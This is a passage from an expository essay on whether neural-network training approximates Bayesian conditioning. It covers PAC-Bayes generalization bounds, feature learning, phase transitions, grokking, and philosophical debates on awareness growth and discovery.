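The marginal-likelihood bound applies to the Bayesian posterior, but the networks in these experiments were trained with SGD and its variants. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied the bound to them by assuming that SGD samples nearly evenly, and took the success of the bounds as support for that assumption. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes a way to make the bound fail, by adding an "attack set" of examples chosen to spoil generalization. The network still fits the original training set, so $P(S)$ and the bound stay the same, but its error on new data changes. The success of the bounds does give the assumption some support, because ordinary SGD could have produced networks that generalize this badly and doesn't.

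The success rules out little else, though. For any learner that makes no training errors, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_B) + \ln\frac{1}{P(S)} .$$

The Bayesian posterior therefore gives the lowest bound, and the bound for any other learner rises slowly with its distance from that posterior. Suppose SGD's distance in the example above is 100. A typical function that SGD finds could then be $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as probable under SGD as under the posterior, but the bound on SGD's error would rise only from 8.7% to 9.6%. The claim that $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S) \approx P_B(f \mid S)$ could therefore be wrong by 43 orders of magnitude with little effect on the bound.

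The gap between 2.3% and 13.4% is also wide enough to accommodate many different learners. The optimisers that Mingard and colleagues compared on MNIST differed in average error by more than a factor of two, yet all share one marginal-likelihood bound. *Position* (2025) points out that the bound depends only on the data and the architecture's function prior, not on the path of training. A learner also need not be Bayesian to reproduce the trends. For example, a method that copies the label of the most similar training image would also do better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The bounds are better evidence that the function prior suits image data than that SGD samples from the corresponding posterior.

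### Bounds from other priors

Many researchers have obtained good bounds from priors unrelated to $P(f)$. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) argues that the best bounds in deep learning have only a limited connection to the marginal likelihood.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, gave the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Starting from SGD's solution, they ran gradient descent on the bound to find a broad Gaussian $Q$ over the weights. Their prior was a Gaussian centred on that run's random initial weights, which is legitimate because they drew those weights without looking at the data. The divergence from this prior depends on how far the weights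 moved from one starting point, whereas $P(f)$ averages over all starting points. The divergence was between about 5,100 and 8,600 for true labels and about 201,000 for random ones, for which the bound was vacuous.

Later work used compression. As in Solomonoff induction, its prior gives a hypothesis a probability of about $2^{-K(h)}$, where $K(h)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity. Any actual description of $l$ bits then gives a usable limit:

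$$\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} \le l \ln 2 + 2\ln l .$$

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied this to networks of practical size but reported that its bounds were far from tight. Lotfi and colleagues improved them in 2022 by training only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix turned into changes to all the weights, and then rounding those numbers to a few levels. Their best MNIST network took 0.38 kilobytes to describe, and the bound on its error over all ten digits was 11.6%, compared with 46% for the 2018 method. On CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, no compressed network both fitted the data and had a useful bound. Full-batch gradient descent gave almost the same bounds as SGD (11.2% and 11.55% on MNIST), which is further evidence that generalization doesn't need the randomness of SGD's batches.

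Language models required changes to the method because their loss has no upper limit and the words in a text are not independent. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, mixed each prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing, which caps the loss, and counted whole documents as examples. This gave non-vacuous bounds for models with more than 800 million weights, but only under extreme compression. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, report that the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. They counted tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of documents and obtained non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-weight model in practical use. But the token-based bound covers only new continuations of contexts that appeared in the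 training data.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level approach. Dividing compute optimally between model size and data gives about 20 training tokens per weight. At three bits per weight, describing the model takes about 0.1 nats per token. The bound multiplies this by the loss of random guessing, about 11 nats, and adds some smaller terms, for a total gap of about 1.8 nats. On the Pythia models, both the bound and the training loss improved with scale.

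The table compares bounds with measured values. The image networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues are convolutional. The last row is a typical case, and its measured value is the training loss.

| Task | Source | Bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two classes | Dziugaite and Roy | 16.1–22.3% | 3.2–3.5% |
| MNIST, two classes | Valle Pérez and colleagues | 13.4% | 2.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | Valle Pérez and colleagues | 17.5% | 7.1% |
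| CIFAR-10, two classes | Valle Pérez and colleagues | 48.5% | 32.0% |
| Predicting the next token | Finzi and colleagues | about 3.8 nats | about 2 nats |

The newest bounds concern fine-tuning, where a description has to cover only the changes to an existing model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy, and 9 to 51 points above that of the original model. They first trained a "teacher" whose changes were far too complex for a useful bound, then trained a highly compressible "student" to imitate it. The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the student's description, regardless of how much search went into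 training the teacher, so a good bound of this kind is no evidence about how training samples functions.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error of models that judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe. In one case, 80 bits were enough to store every change that fine-tuning made to an eight-billion-weight model. If a judge with so short a description made no errors on 792 training examples, its bound would be about 8%. On a dataset of 300,567 examples, the most compressed judges had bounds of 16.9% to 22.6%. Judges fine-tuned with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small add-on to a frozen model, had measured error 2.1 to 6.7 points lower, but their bounds were vacuous. This is because describing the LoRA changes took at least 800,000 bits, more than it would take to list all the yes-or-no labels.

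### Priors that use some of the data

*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) calls a prior chosen without any data a "wild guess" about where learning will end. But the theorems require the prior to be independent only of the examples used to measure the training error, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) explains. One can therefore split the training set into $S_1$ and $S_2$, use $S_1$ to choose the prior, and compute the bound on $S_2$. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) shows that the prior may even depend on every example, provided that no single example influences it much and the bound includes a correction.

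The marginal likelihood shows why splitting helps. By the rules of probability,

$$\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} = \ln\frac{1}{P(S_1)} + \ln\frac{1}{P(S_2 \mid S_1)} .$$

Suppose that, of the 900 nats in the earlier example, the first 5,000 examples ($S_1$) account for 700 and the last 5,000 ($S_2$) for 200. If the posterior after $S_1$ serves as the prior for $S_2$, the bound becomes $1 - e^{-(200+13.8)/4{,}999} \approx 4.2\%$, less than half of the original 8.7%, even though the final posterior is the same in both calculations. According to *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020), a data-dependent prior can turn a vacuous bound into a useful one.

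In practice, researchers usually train a network on $S_1$ and centre the prior on the result. Lotfi and colleagues did this in their 2022 study, with large effects on the bounds:

| Dataset | Bound on error, data-free prior | Bound on error, data-dependent prior |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

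They nevertheless argue that the looser bounds explain more. With a data-dependent prior, almost all the learning can happen while the prior is being chosen, leaving the divergence close to zero. The bound then amounts to testing a finished network on held-out examples, which is a good way to measure error but doesn't explain why the network generalizes. Similarly, in fine-tuning, the prior is built around a pretrained model, so the bound explains nothing about pretraining.

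Data-dependent priors are compatible with one prior fixed at initialization if they come from conditioning that prior on $S_1$, as in the calculation with 700 and 200. But the theorems also allow priors that don't come from conditioning. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) notes that the first part of the data can define the set of hypotheses as well as the prior. Someone who saw from $S_1$ that no threshold unit fits XOR could switch to a network with a hidden layer, give it a new prior, and get a valid bound from $S_2$. A tight bound with a data-dependent prior is therefore not evidence that a single original prior accounts for what the network learned.

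### What the guarantee leaves out

All of these bounds assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. Lamb and colleagues note that a new bound is needed if the chatbot, its instructions or the kinds of questions people ask change. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee also fails in a new domain unless labelled examples from that domain are available.

The bounds also give no information about hypotheses missing from the prior. Suppose the threshold unit receives 10,000 examples of XOR, with all four inputs equally common. No setting fits, so there is no Bayesian posterior, but McAllester's preliminary bound still works. OR is wrong on one input in four, and its prior probability is 1/16, so at 99% confidence its error is at most about

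$$0.25 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 16 + \ln 100}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.27 .$$

This guarantee for OR is correct and nearly exact. It would be the same whether or not a function outside the unit's support, such as XOR, made no errors.

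## New features and sudden abilities under a fixed prior

Trained networks often contain internal features they lacked at the start, such as a unit that responds to one pattern in the input. Some of their abilities also appear abruptly, after a long period without visible progress. Exact Bayesian conditioning can produce both, even though they look like discovery and seem not to fit a learner that only discards functions from a list drawn up before training.

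### Features from conditioning alone

The small network that computes XOR shows how features can arise this way. Under the prior, each of its two hidden units has a 1/2 chance of computing a constant, which carries no information about the input. Neither unit is constant in any of the 16 settings that compute XOR, so conditioning on the four XOR examples lowers each unit's chance of being constant from 1/2 to 0.

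The hidden units also become coordinated. Under the prior, if one unit computes OR, the other has a 1/8 chance of computing NAND or its opposite, AND. Under the posterior, it always computes one of those two. This happens without changing the prior or using gradient descent.

This effect vanishes in the infinitely wide networks behind the Gaussian-process estimates. Conditioning still changes the network's output, but so many hidden units share the change that each one keeps its prior distribution. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lecture notes* that the internal representations of such a network do not depend on the training labels.

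Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, analyzed networks of finite width. They used Langevin dynamics, which samples from the posterior in the long run, to train networks with 512 hidden ReLUs on the parity of four bits out of 35. With 100 training examples, the hidden units barely aligned with the target. With 1,000, a few units aligned strongly. In one trained network, only nine of the 512 correlated highly with the target, and those nine had much larger weights on the four relevant bits than on the others. The change came abruptly at a critical training set size, while the matching Gaussian process improved smoothly.

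Their theory explains the jump as a competition between two parts of the posterior. The prior favours small weights that point in no particular direction, while the likelihood favours hidden units whose outputs correlate with the labels. In the theory, each unit interacts only with the average of all the others, and that average must be consistent with the behaviour it produces. With little data, the only consistent solution is one where units don't align with the target. Above a critical amount of data, that solution becomes unstable and units align.

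This simple version predicted roughly when the change begins but greatly underestimated how much generalization improves afterwards. Giving each input its own adjustable weight variance corrected most of the error. These variances are only part of the approximation, and the Langevin training itself used an ordinary, fixed Gaussian prior.

Mingard, a co-author of this paper, had argued in an exchange with the commenter interstice that learned features don't improve the inductive bias. On this parity task, however, the finite network's posterior generalizes much better than the Gaussian process because its features adapt. A Gaussian process can therefore be a poor approximation to a finite network's posterior, as interstice suspected. But the finite network's posterior is also Bayesian, so the result isn't evidence against conditioning.

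*Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, showing that conditioning a wide network on data selects its output function and its internal kernel jointly. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are in the hidden layers' representations, but Gaussian-process theory treats it as fixed in advance.

Which features emerge also depends on the architecture. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary deep networks with recurrent ones, which use the same weights at every step. When the learning signal was weak, the two developed the same representations. When it was strong enough to overcome the randomness of the weights, only the recurrent networks developed representations that were correlated across steps.

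A Bayesian learner can also acquire many features one after another. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studied an ideal learner that sees noisy outputs from a teacher network. It knows everything about how the teacher produces the data except the incoming weights of the hidden units, which are the features. Let $v_i$ be feature $i$'s weight in the output, $d$ the number of inputs, $\Delta$ the noise variance and $\varepsilon$ the learner's error. After $n$ examples, the learner can recover feature $i$ only if

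$$\frac{n}{d} \cdot \frac{v_i^2}{\Delta + \varepsilon}$$

exceeds a threshold set by the activation function. Below the threshold, the learner's estimate of the feature is uninformative, and at the threshold its accuracy jumps. As data accumulate, the features cross the threshold in order of importance, and the error falls in steps. If $v_i$ is proportional to $1/i$, four times as much data doubles the number of features learned.

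Networks trained with Adam came close to the ideal error when they had about as many hidden units as there were learnable features. The derivation is heuristic, and the simulations that check it started from the teacher's learnable features. The simulations therefore support the theory's description of the posterior, but they don't show that a sampler could find those features on its own.

### New features that don't help

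A network can change a great deal internally without learning anything useful. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compares identical networks trained on true labels and on shuffled ones. Nothing learned from shuffled labels generalizes, so a measure of feature learning that predicts generalization should differ between the two.

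Most measures failed this test. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the neural tangent kernel changed about as much with shuffled labels as with true ones. For fully connected networks learning "staircase" functions, which combine simple terms with progressively more complex ones, the change in the kernel did distinguish true labels from shuffled ones when there were more than about 3,000 examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference and left the error almost unchanged. A measure based on the last hidden layer failed on both tasks.

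The paper proposes judging features by how much the network outperforms a kernel method that keeps the initial features. On staircase functions, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower with more than about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the two methods did about equally well up to roughly 10,000 examples. This may help explain why Gaussian processes matched trained networks so closely on image tasks of that size.

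### Free energy and abrupt switches

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, explains how a posterior can change abruptly under a fixed prior. It covers models such as neural networks, in which many weight settings compute the same function. For a solution with average loss $L$ per example, the prior probability of the nearby weight settings with loss at most $L + \epsilon$ falls roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The exponent $\lambda$, called the learning coefficient, measures the solution's effective complexity.

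If the loss around the solution curves upwards quadratically in $k$ directions and is flat in all others, then $\lambda = k/2$. The flat directions add nothing to $\lambda$, so a hidden unit that contributes nothing to the output leaves $\lambda$ low, however many incoming weights it has.

With $n$ examples, an excess loss of $1/n$ lowers the likelihood only by a factor of $e$, so the posterior covers weight settings within about $1/n$ of the best loss. That region has a prior probability of about $n^{-\lambda}$ and a likelihood of about $e^{-nL}$. The negative logarithm of their product is the free energy:

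$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n .$$

The solution with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability.

Suppose a network with 120 weights has two solutions. The simple one has $L = 0.10$ and constrains ten directions, so $\lambda = 5$. The complex one has $L = 0.08$ and constrains all 120, so $\lambda = 60$. The log odds in favour of the complex solution are then $0.02\,n - 55 \ln n$.

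| Training examples | Advantage from fit, 0.02n | Cost of complexity, 55 ln n | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 380 | 10^156 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 27,000 | 540 | 561 | 1.6 billion to 1 for the simple solution |
| 28,177 | 564 | 564 | even |
| 29,000 | 580 | 565 | 2.9 million to 1 for the complex solution |
| 40,000 | 800 | 583 | 10^94 to 1 for the complex solution |

The posterior switches from the simple solution to the complex one near 28,000 examples. Within about 500 examples, the odds go from 100 to 1 for the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it. Samples from the posterior at 27,000 and 29,000 examples would look as if they came from two different learners. Yet each extra example changes the odds by only about 2%, and both solutions had positive prior probability. Whether such a jump counts as awareness growth is a separate question.

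This calculation needs a graded likelihood. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the odds between two surviving functions never change, so the most probable function remains the most probable until an example rules it out.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, observed a switch of this kind in a tiny network that compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them. Each input corresponds to a point in the plane, and many of the network's solutions arrange these points in regular polygons. A pentagon, which leaves out one input, has a loss of 0.069 and $\lambda = 7$. A hexagon has a lower loss of 0.048, but its $\lambda$ is higher, at 8.5, because the sixth point constrains three more weights. The theory predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. In samples from the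 posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700.

### How a copying head appears

Language models acquire some abilities abruptly. A well-known example is the induction head, a circuit that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, the circuit predicts B the next time A appears. Its first part is a copying head, which uses attention to pass on the previous token at each position. Attention is the mechanism in a transformer that sets how much each position in a text draws on every other.

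In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention head whose correct output at each position is the token before it. They derived the posterior over attention patterns and reduced it to two numbers, which measure how strongly the head attends to all positions evenly and how strongly it attends to the previous position.

In standard (softmax) attention, each position's attention weights are positive and add up to 1. The negative log posterior then has two minima, one near even attention and one near copying. They are equally low at about 300 training sequences, and beyond that the copying minimum is lower. The most probable pattern therefore jumps from near-even attention to near copying, and the loss drops suddenly.

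Linear attention, a simplified version without that constraint, has no second jump. The head attends evenly to all positions by 100 sequences, and the copying pattern begins to show at about 300 and is sharp by 800. So whether the ability appears suddenly depends on the architecture, even when the task is the same.

Networks trained with Adam and those sampled by Langevin dynamics both followed the predicted curves. For linear attention, however, Lavie and colleagues reported only the training runs that reached the best solution, though every run with softmax attention reached it. Their theory assumes a single layer, strong regularization and a very large internal dimension. The training labels in their setup directly specify what to copy, whereas language models learn to copy as a by-product of predicting the next token.

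### More data or more training time

In the examples so far, the posterior switches as the training set grows, and seeing the switch requires sampling or training a new network at each size. An induction head in a language model, by contrast, appears during a single training run. Networks can even change abruptly while training repeatedly on the same examples. Exact conditioning doesn't describe such a change, because a given training set has only one posterior, however long training lasts.

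Chen and colleagues compared switches during training with switches in the posterior as data grow, using their six-input network. During SGD on 1,000 fixed examples, the loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly as the network moved from one arrangement of points to another. The estimated learning coefficient rose with each drop. But they never saw SGD move from a pentagon to a hexagon, the clearest switch in the posterior. They conclude that neither kind of switch has to accompany the other, since a barrier can separate two solutions during training. They propose a weaker hypothesis, that each switch during training has a counterpart in the posterior, though two of the switches they observed may be exceptions.

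Grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after fitting its training set, is the best-known switch over training time. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) treat grokking as a move between two regions of weight space that both fit the training data. The memorizing region has a higher learning coefficient, $\lambda$, than the generalizing one. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 and estimated $\lambda$ from the training data alone. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved.

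The evidence for this ranking comes mainly from the measured curve. With 1,024 hidden units, the paper's formula for a typical generalizing solution gives a $\lambda$ of about 81,000. Its upper limit for a memorizing solution is about 27,000, though that limit treats the first layer as frozen. The formulas give the expected order only if the generalizing network effectively uses fewer than about a third of its hidden units.

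If the ranking is right, grokking differs from the switch near 28,000 examples, where the complex solution took over as data accumulated because it fitted better. In grokking, both solutions fit about equally well, so the simpler one has the lower free energy at every training set size. With $\lambda = 5$ for the simpler solution, $\lambda = 60$ for the complex one, equal losses and 2,000 examples, the odds in favour of the simpler solution would be $2{,}000^{55}$, or about $10^{181}$, to 1. An exact Bayesian learner would generalize at once, so the delay would come entirely from the optimiser.

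*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence for such a delay. Members of the same group had earlier found, by sampling, that generalizing networks fill far more of weight space than memorizing ones, with no bottleneck between them. Networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, still continued to memorize for a long time.

Chan and colleagues measured how far the weights of a small transformer moved every 20 passes through the data. That distance fell from about 1 at the start to 0.01 after 100 passes, and to about 0.0001 after 10,000. While the network was memorizing, its weights moved along a nearly straight path, even when the researchers added slight noise. Physicists see similar behaviour in glass, whose atoms get stuck before they reach their most stable arrangement.

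Whenever the network's path became too straight, they then swapped about 1% of the weights in each layer at random, rejecting swaps that raised the loss too much. This greatly shortened the delay, as did adding large random noise. The network had been slow to reach the larger region even though the volumes posed no barrier.

Grokking therefore limits the claim that $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S) \approx P_B(f \mid S)$. Mingard and colleagues normally stopped training after the first pass through the training data without errors. On a grokking task, this would select a memorizing network, which probably computes a function with very little posterior probability. The two distributions might agree much better after further training. The hypothesis must therefore include a training time, which the definition of the posterior does not specify.

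Theory also predicts long delays before features form. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) calculates when the hidden units of a student network begin to match those of its teacher during gradient training. The number of samples required grows as the $r$-th power of the width, where $r$ depends on the activation function. For $r = 3$, doubling the width requires eight times as many samples. In the related setting that Barbier and colleagues analysed, the amount of data an ideal Bayesian learner needs grows only as the square of the network's size.

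### The same function with different robustness

Even after grokking, a trained network can differ from a typical network in weight space. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, July 2026) compared two transformers that added numbers modulo 67 with perfect test accuracy. One was trained with AdamW, and the other was sampled at equilibrium, meaning that it came from the largest volume of weight space at its training loss. Both had about 215,000 weights and the same weight norm.

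They then trained both networks with AdamW on the original examples plus 500 new ones, until each network had memorized nearly all of them. The table shows accuracy on the original test examples afterwards.

| New examples | Trained with AdamW | Sampled at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 75% | about 95% |
| $x^2 + y$ modulo 37 | about 84% | above 98% |
| $x + y$ modulo 37 | about 97% | about 100% |

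The gap was largest when the new examples had no pattern and narrowed as they became more like the original task. The sampled network kept more of its old ability even though its weights generally moved further during this second round of training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ability survived because the network lay in a larger region of good solutions. Its attention and middle layers also spread information over many more directions, which may have provided spare capacity.

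The comparison uses only two starting networks, one of each type, for all ten repetitions with each kind of new data. The sampled network also had a higher training loss, about 0.37 compared with 0.14 for the one trained with AdamW. The experiment covers only modular arithmetic, so it is unclear whether larger models would show the same gap.

Even so, comparisons of functions cannot detect the difference between these two networks. Both labeled every original training and test example correctly, so they computed the same function by the definition used in those comparisons, but their weights led to different results when training continued. In exact Bayesian inference, the final posterior depends only on the prior and all the data, whatever order the examples arrive in. With gradient descent, what a network retains also depends on its particular weights, since many weight settings give the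 same function.

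## Whether learning within a fixed function space can be discovery

New internal features and sudden abilities can look like discoveries, yet an exact Bayesian learner with a fixed prior can acquire both. A deflationary argument goes further and concludes that training never leads to anything really new:

1. A network's architecture fixes the set of functions it can compute.
2. Random initialization gives each of these functions a probability.
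3. Training approximately conditions those probabilities on the training set.
4. Conditioning never adds a possibility.
5. Therefore, every function that training finds was in the network's space of possibilities from the start, and finding it is not a discovery.

The last line claims that the function was already in the space and that training did not discover it. The premises support the first claim, but the second also requires assuming that a discovery must come from outside the learner's earlier space of possibilities.

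### Testing the premises

The premise about architecture holds for any network whose inputs, outputs and connections stay the same throughout training. A network with a million 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so it can compute at most that many functions, and training can't add any others.

The premise about initialization is nearly always true, but the prior can give zero probability to functions that the architecture allows. Suppose a unit has one input $x$, one weight $w$ and no bias, and outputs 1 when $wx > 0$ and 0 otherwise. On the inputs 1 and −1, a positive weight gives the labels 1 and 0, a negative weight gives 0 and 1, and a weight of exactly zero gives 0 and 0. A weight drawn from a Gaussian has zero probability of being exactly zero. If a training method sets very small weights to zero, as some methods for shrinking networks do, it can end at a function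 outside the prior's support.

Experiments test only the premise about training, and their results are mixed. SGD came close to the Bayesian posterior on MNIST with 10,000 images but not with 16, and on large parities it probably cannot come close in any feasible time. But the conclusion hardly depends on this premise. Any method that changes only the weights ends with a function from the original list, because every setting of the weights computes one. This holds even for a method that always picks the least probable function that fits the data.

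The architecture therefore fixes the function space without any Bayesian claim. The Bayesian premises add that if training conditions on the data with an all-or-nothing likelihood, the odds between any two functions that fit the data were also set before training. This claim is more interesting than the claim that the space is fixed, because it could be false.

Under exact conditioning, the prior must already include the learned function, but nearly all the information about which function to choose can still come from the data. Suppose the posterior puts almost all its mass on one function $f$. Since $P_B(f \mid S) = P(f)/P(S)$, the marginal likelihood $P(S)$ is close to $P(f)$, and the data have supplied about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits of information. If $P(f) = 2^{-100}$, that is 100 bits, enough to pick one item from a list of $10^{30}$.

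### What should happen to old beliefs

Philosophers and economists have studied what a learner should do when the list of possibilities changes. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds of awareness growth, expansion and refinement. In their cinema example, a person's awareness expands when she realizes that the film could be a drama, because this adds a possibility incompatible with the old ones. If she instead realizes that the dialogue could be easy or difficult, her awareness is refined, because each old possibility splits in two.

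The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for both kinds in 2013, which they named reverse Bayesianism. If $A$ and $B$ are old possibilities that exclude each other, and both had positive probability, then the new probabilities $P_+$ should satisfy

$$\frac{P_+(A)}{P_+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} .$$

Suppose the person gave thrillers a probability of 0.6 and comedies 0.4, and now gives dramas 0.2. Under the rule, she lowers thrillers to 0.48 and comedies to 0.32, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. If she later learns that the film is not a drama, conditioning restores the original 0.6 and 0.4.

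Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule in restricted settings but reject it as a general requirement. In one of their counterexamples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced they are having an affair. Someone then suggests a possibility that had not occurred to him, that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He now finds an affair less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship, although he had already considered both.

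A defender of the rule could say that the man first becomes aware of the party, keeping the old ratios, and then revises them in a second step. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be a spontaneous change of mind without new evidence. In their view, new possibilities alter how a person understands the old ones, so there is no general way to separate the beliefs that should change from those that should stay.

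Becoming aware of something can also be evidence in itself. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont describe someone who is fairly sure he understands a situation completely. He sees another person act strangely and concludes that the other person is irrational. Then he learns of a relevant fact he had never considered, realizes his understanding was incomplete, and thinks it more likely that the other person had a good reason. In their model, an agent represents what he cannot yet name with "shadow propositions", placeholders that he may later match with real propositions.

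Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives two cases that together cause more trouble for the rule. In one, a guest in a shared flat hears singing in the shower and gives probability 0.5 each to the landlord and Bob, the only tenant she knows of. Then she realizes there may be another tenant. She might reasonably move to 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant. The odds between the landlord and Bob stay the same, but the probability that a tenant is singing rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

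In Mahtani's other case, someone is about to see a fair coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she gives heads and the lion 0.5 each. If she realizes that some coins show Stonehenge instead, heads should stay at 0.5, while the lion might fall to 0.4 and Stonehenge get 0.1, which changes the odds between heads and the lion. The starting probabilities have the same structure in both cases, so no rule based only on them can give the right answer in both. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by dividing awareness growth into two stages, and argues that we need a theory of how awareness changes before we can say how beliefs should extend to the new possibilities.

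### Attitudes to the unconsidered

Mahtani's own explanation is that people already have attitudes towards many possibilities they have never consciously considered. A guest on her first visit would be only mildly surprised to learn of another tenant, whereas a close friend who had stayed in the flat many times would be astonished. This difference would have no psychological explanation if neither had any earlier attitude towards the possibility. Mahtani suggests that both may have had a degree of belief in it all along, evident only in how they would react. On this view, some apparent awareness growth is ordinary conditioning of a prior that the person is only partly aware of having.

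De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that standard Bayesian theory can treat all awareness growth as refinement. Someone who has never heard of short stories thinks a wrapped book may be a novel or poems. De Canson also gives her a third possibility, "something else", called a catch-all. When she learns about short stories, the catch-all splits into "short stories" and "something else still". She can now tell apart cases that she previously lumped together, although nothing has been added to the space from outside.

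Critics object that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a possibility without knowing its content. De Canson answers that people sometimes can. For instance, a book given by someone who loves experimental literature is probably neither a novel nor poems. The case is harder if the reader is certain that every book is one or the other, because then there is no catch-all to split. De Canson attributes this difficulty to a wider problem with Bayesian theory, which requires people to know all logical or necessary truths, and says awareness growth adds nothing new to that problem.

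A learner can even predict how often new things will turn up without being able to name them. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, analyses rules of this kind, some of which come from the study of undiscovered species. After $T$ observations that include $k$ different species, one such rule gives the next observation a probability of

$$\frac{\alpha k + \theta}{T + \theta}$$

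of being a new species, where $\alpha$ and $\theta$ are constants. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1$, nine observations of four species give $3/10$. The learner has a fixed prior over patterns of repetition, such as "the third animal belongs to the same species as the first". That prior includes the event that something new appears, but contains no description of what it will be.

### What counts as a possibility for a network

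If a network's possibilities are the functions it can compute, training involves no awareness growth on any of these accounts. The network also has no catch-all, because the probabilities of those functions already add up to 1, which leaves no probability for any others. When the data rule out every function the network can compute, as XOR data do for a single threshold unit, conditioning is undefined.

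An engineer can then expand the list by adding a hidden layer, but the usual way of doing this violates reverse Bayesianism. For the threshold unit with sixteen settings, the function "always 1" is four times as probable as AND. Of the 4,096 settings of the small network that can compute XOR, 1,616 compute "always 1" and 96 compute AND, so the odds rise from 4 to 1 to almost 17 to 1. They rise because the larger network has more ways to produce constant functions, although the engineer has learned nothing that favours them.

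Training looks different if a network's possibilities are the distinctions it makes between inputs. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) provides a suitable framework, which separates a fixed set of states from the events that an agent can conceive of. In its example, a patient gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to diseases A, B and C. A doctor tells him that C has two variants and that tests have ruled out one of them. The patient cannot condition on this yet, because he had no probability for either variant. He can first split C's probability, perhaps into 1/8 and 1/8, and then condition, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the remaining variant of C. The set of states contained both variants from the start, but the patient's set of events grew.

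Something similar can happen inside a network. For example, a hidden layer might have two on-off units and take the digits 0 to 9 as input. Before training, both units happen to switch on for digits of 5 or more, so the layer sorts the digits into two groups. These groups can be combined into four events (no digit, a low digit, a high digit, any digit). After training, one unit still responds to high digits but the other responds to even ones, so the layer sorts the digits into four groups, which give 16 events. One of the new events is "even digit", which a later layer that receives only these two units' outputs could not have responded to before training.

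This fits de Canson's description of awareness growth as finer discernment, and it is compatible with exact conditioning on a fixed list of functions. But training can also remove distinctions, which would make the network less aware in this sense. Also, units in real networks usually have continuous outputs, so a wide network with random weights responds at least slightly differently to almost any two images. By a strict standard, it already makes those distinctions before training begins. We would have to ask which distinctions the later layers can use easily, and the answer depends on what "easily" means.

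### Fodor's puzzle

The deflationary argument resembles an older one about people. From 1975 onwards, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a basic concept by testing hypotheses. Suppose a child learns the word "carburettor" by guessing what it applies to and checking the guess against examples. At some point she has to test the hypothesis that it applies to carburettors, and she can't form that hypothesis unless she already has the concept.

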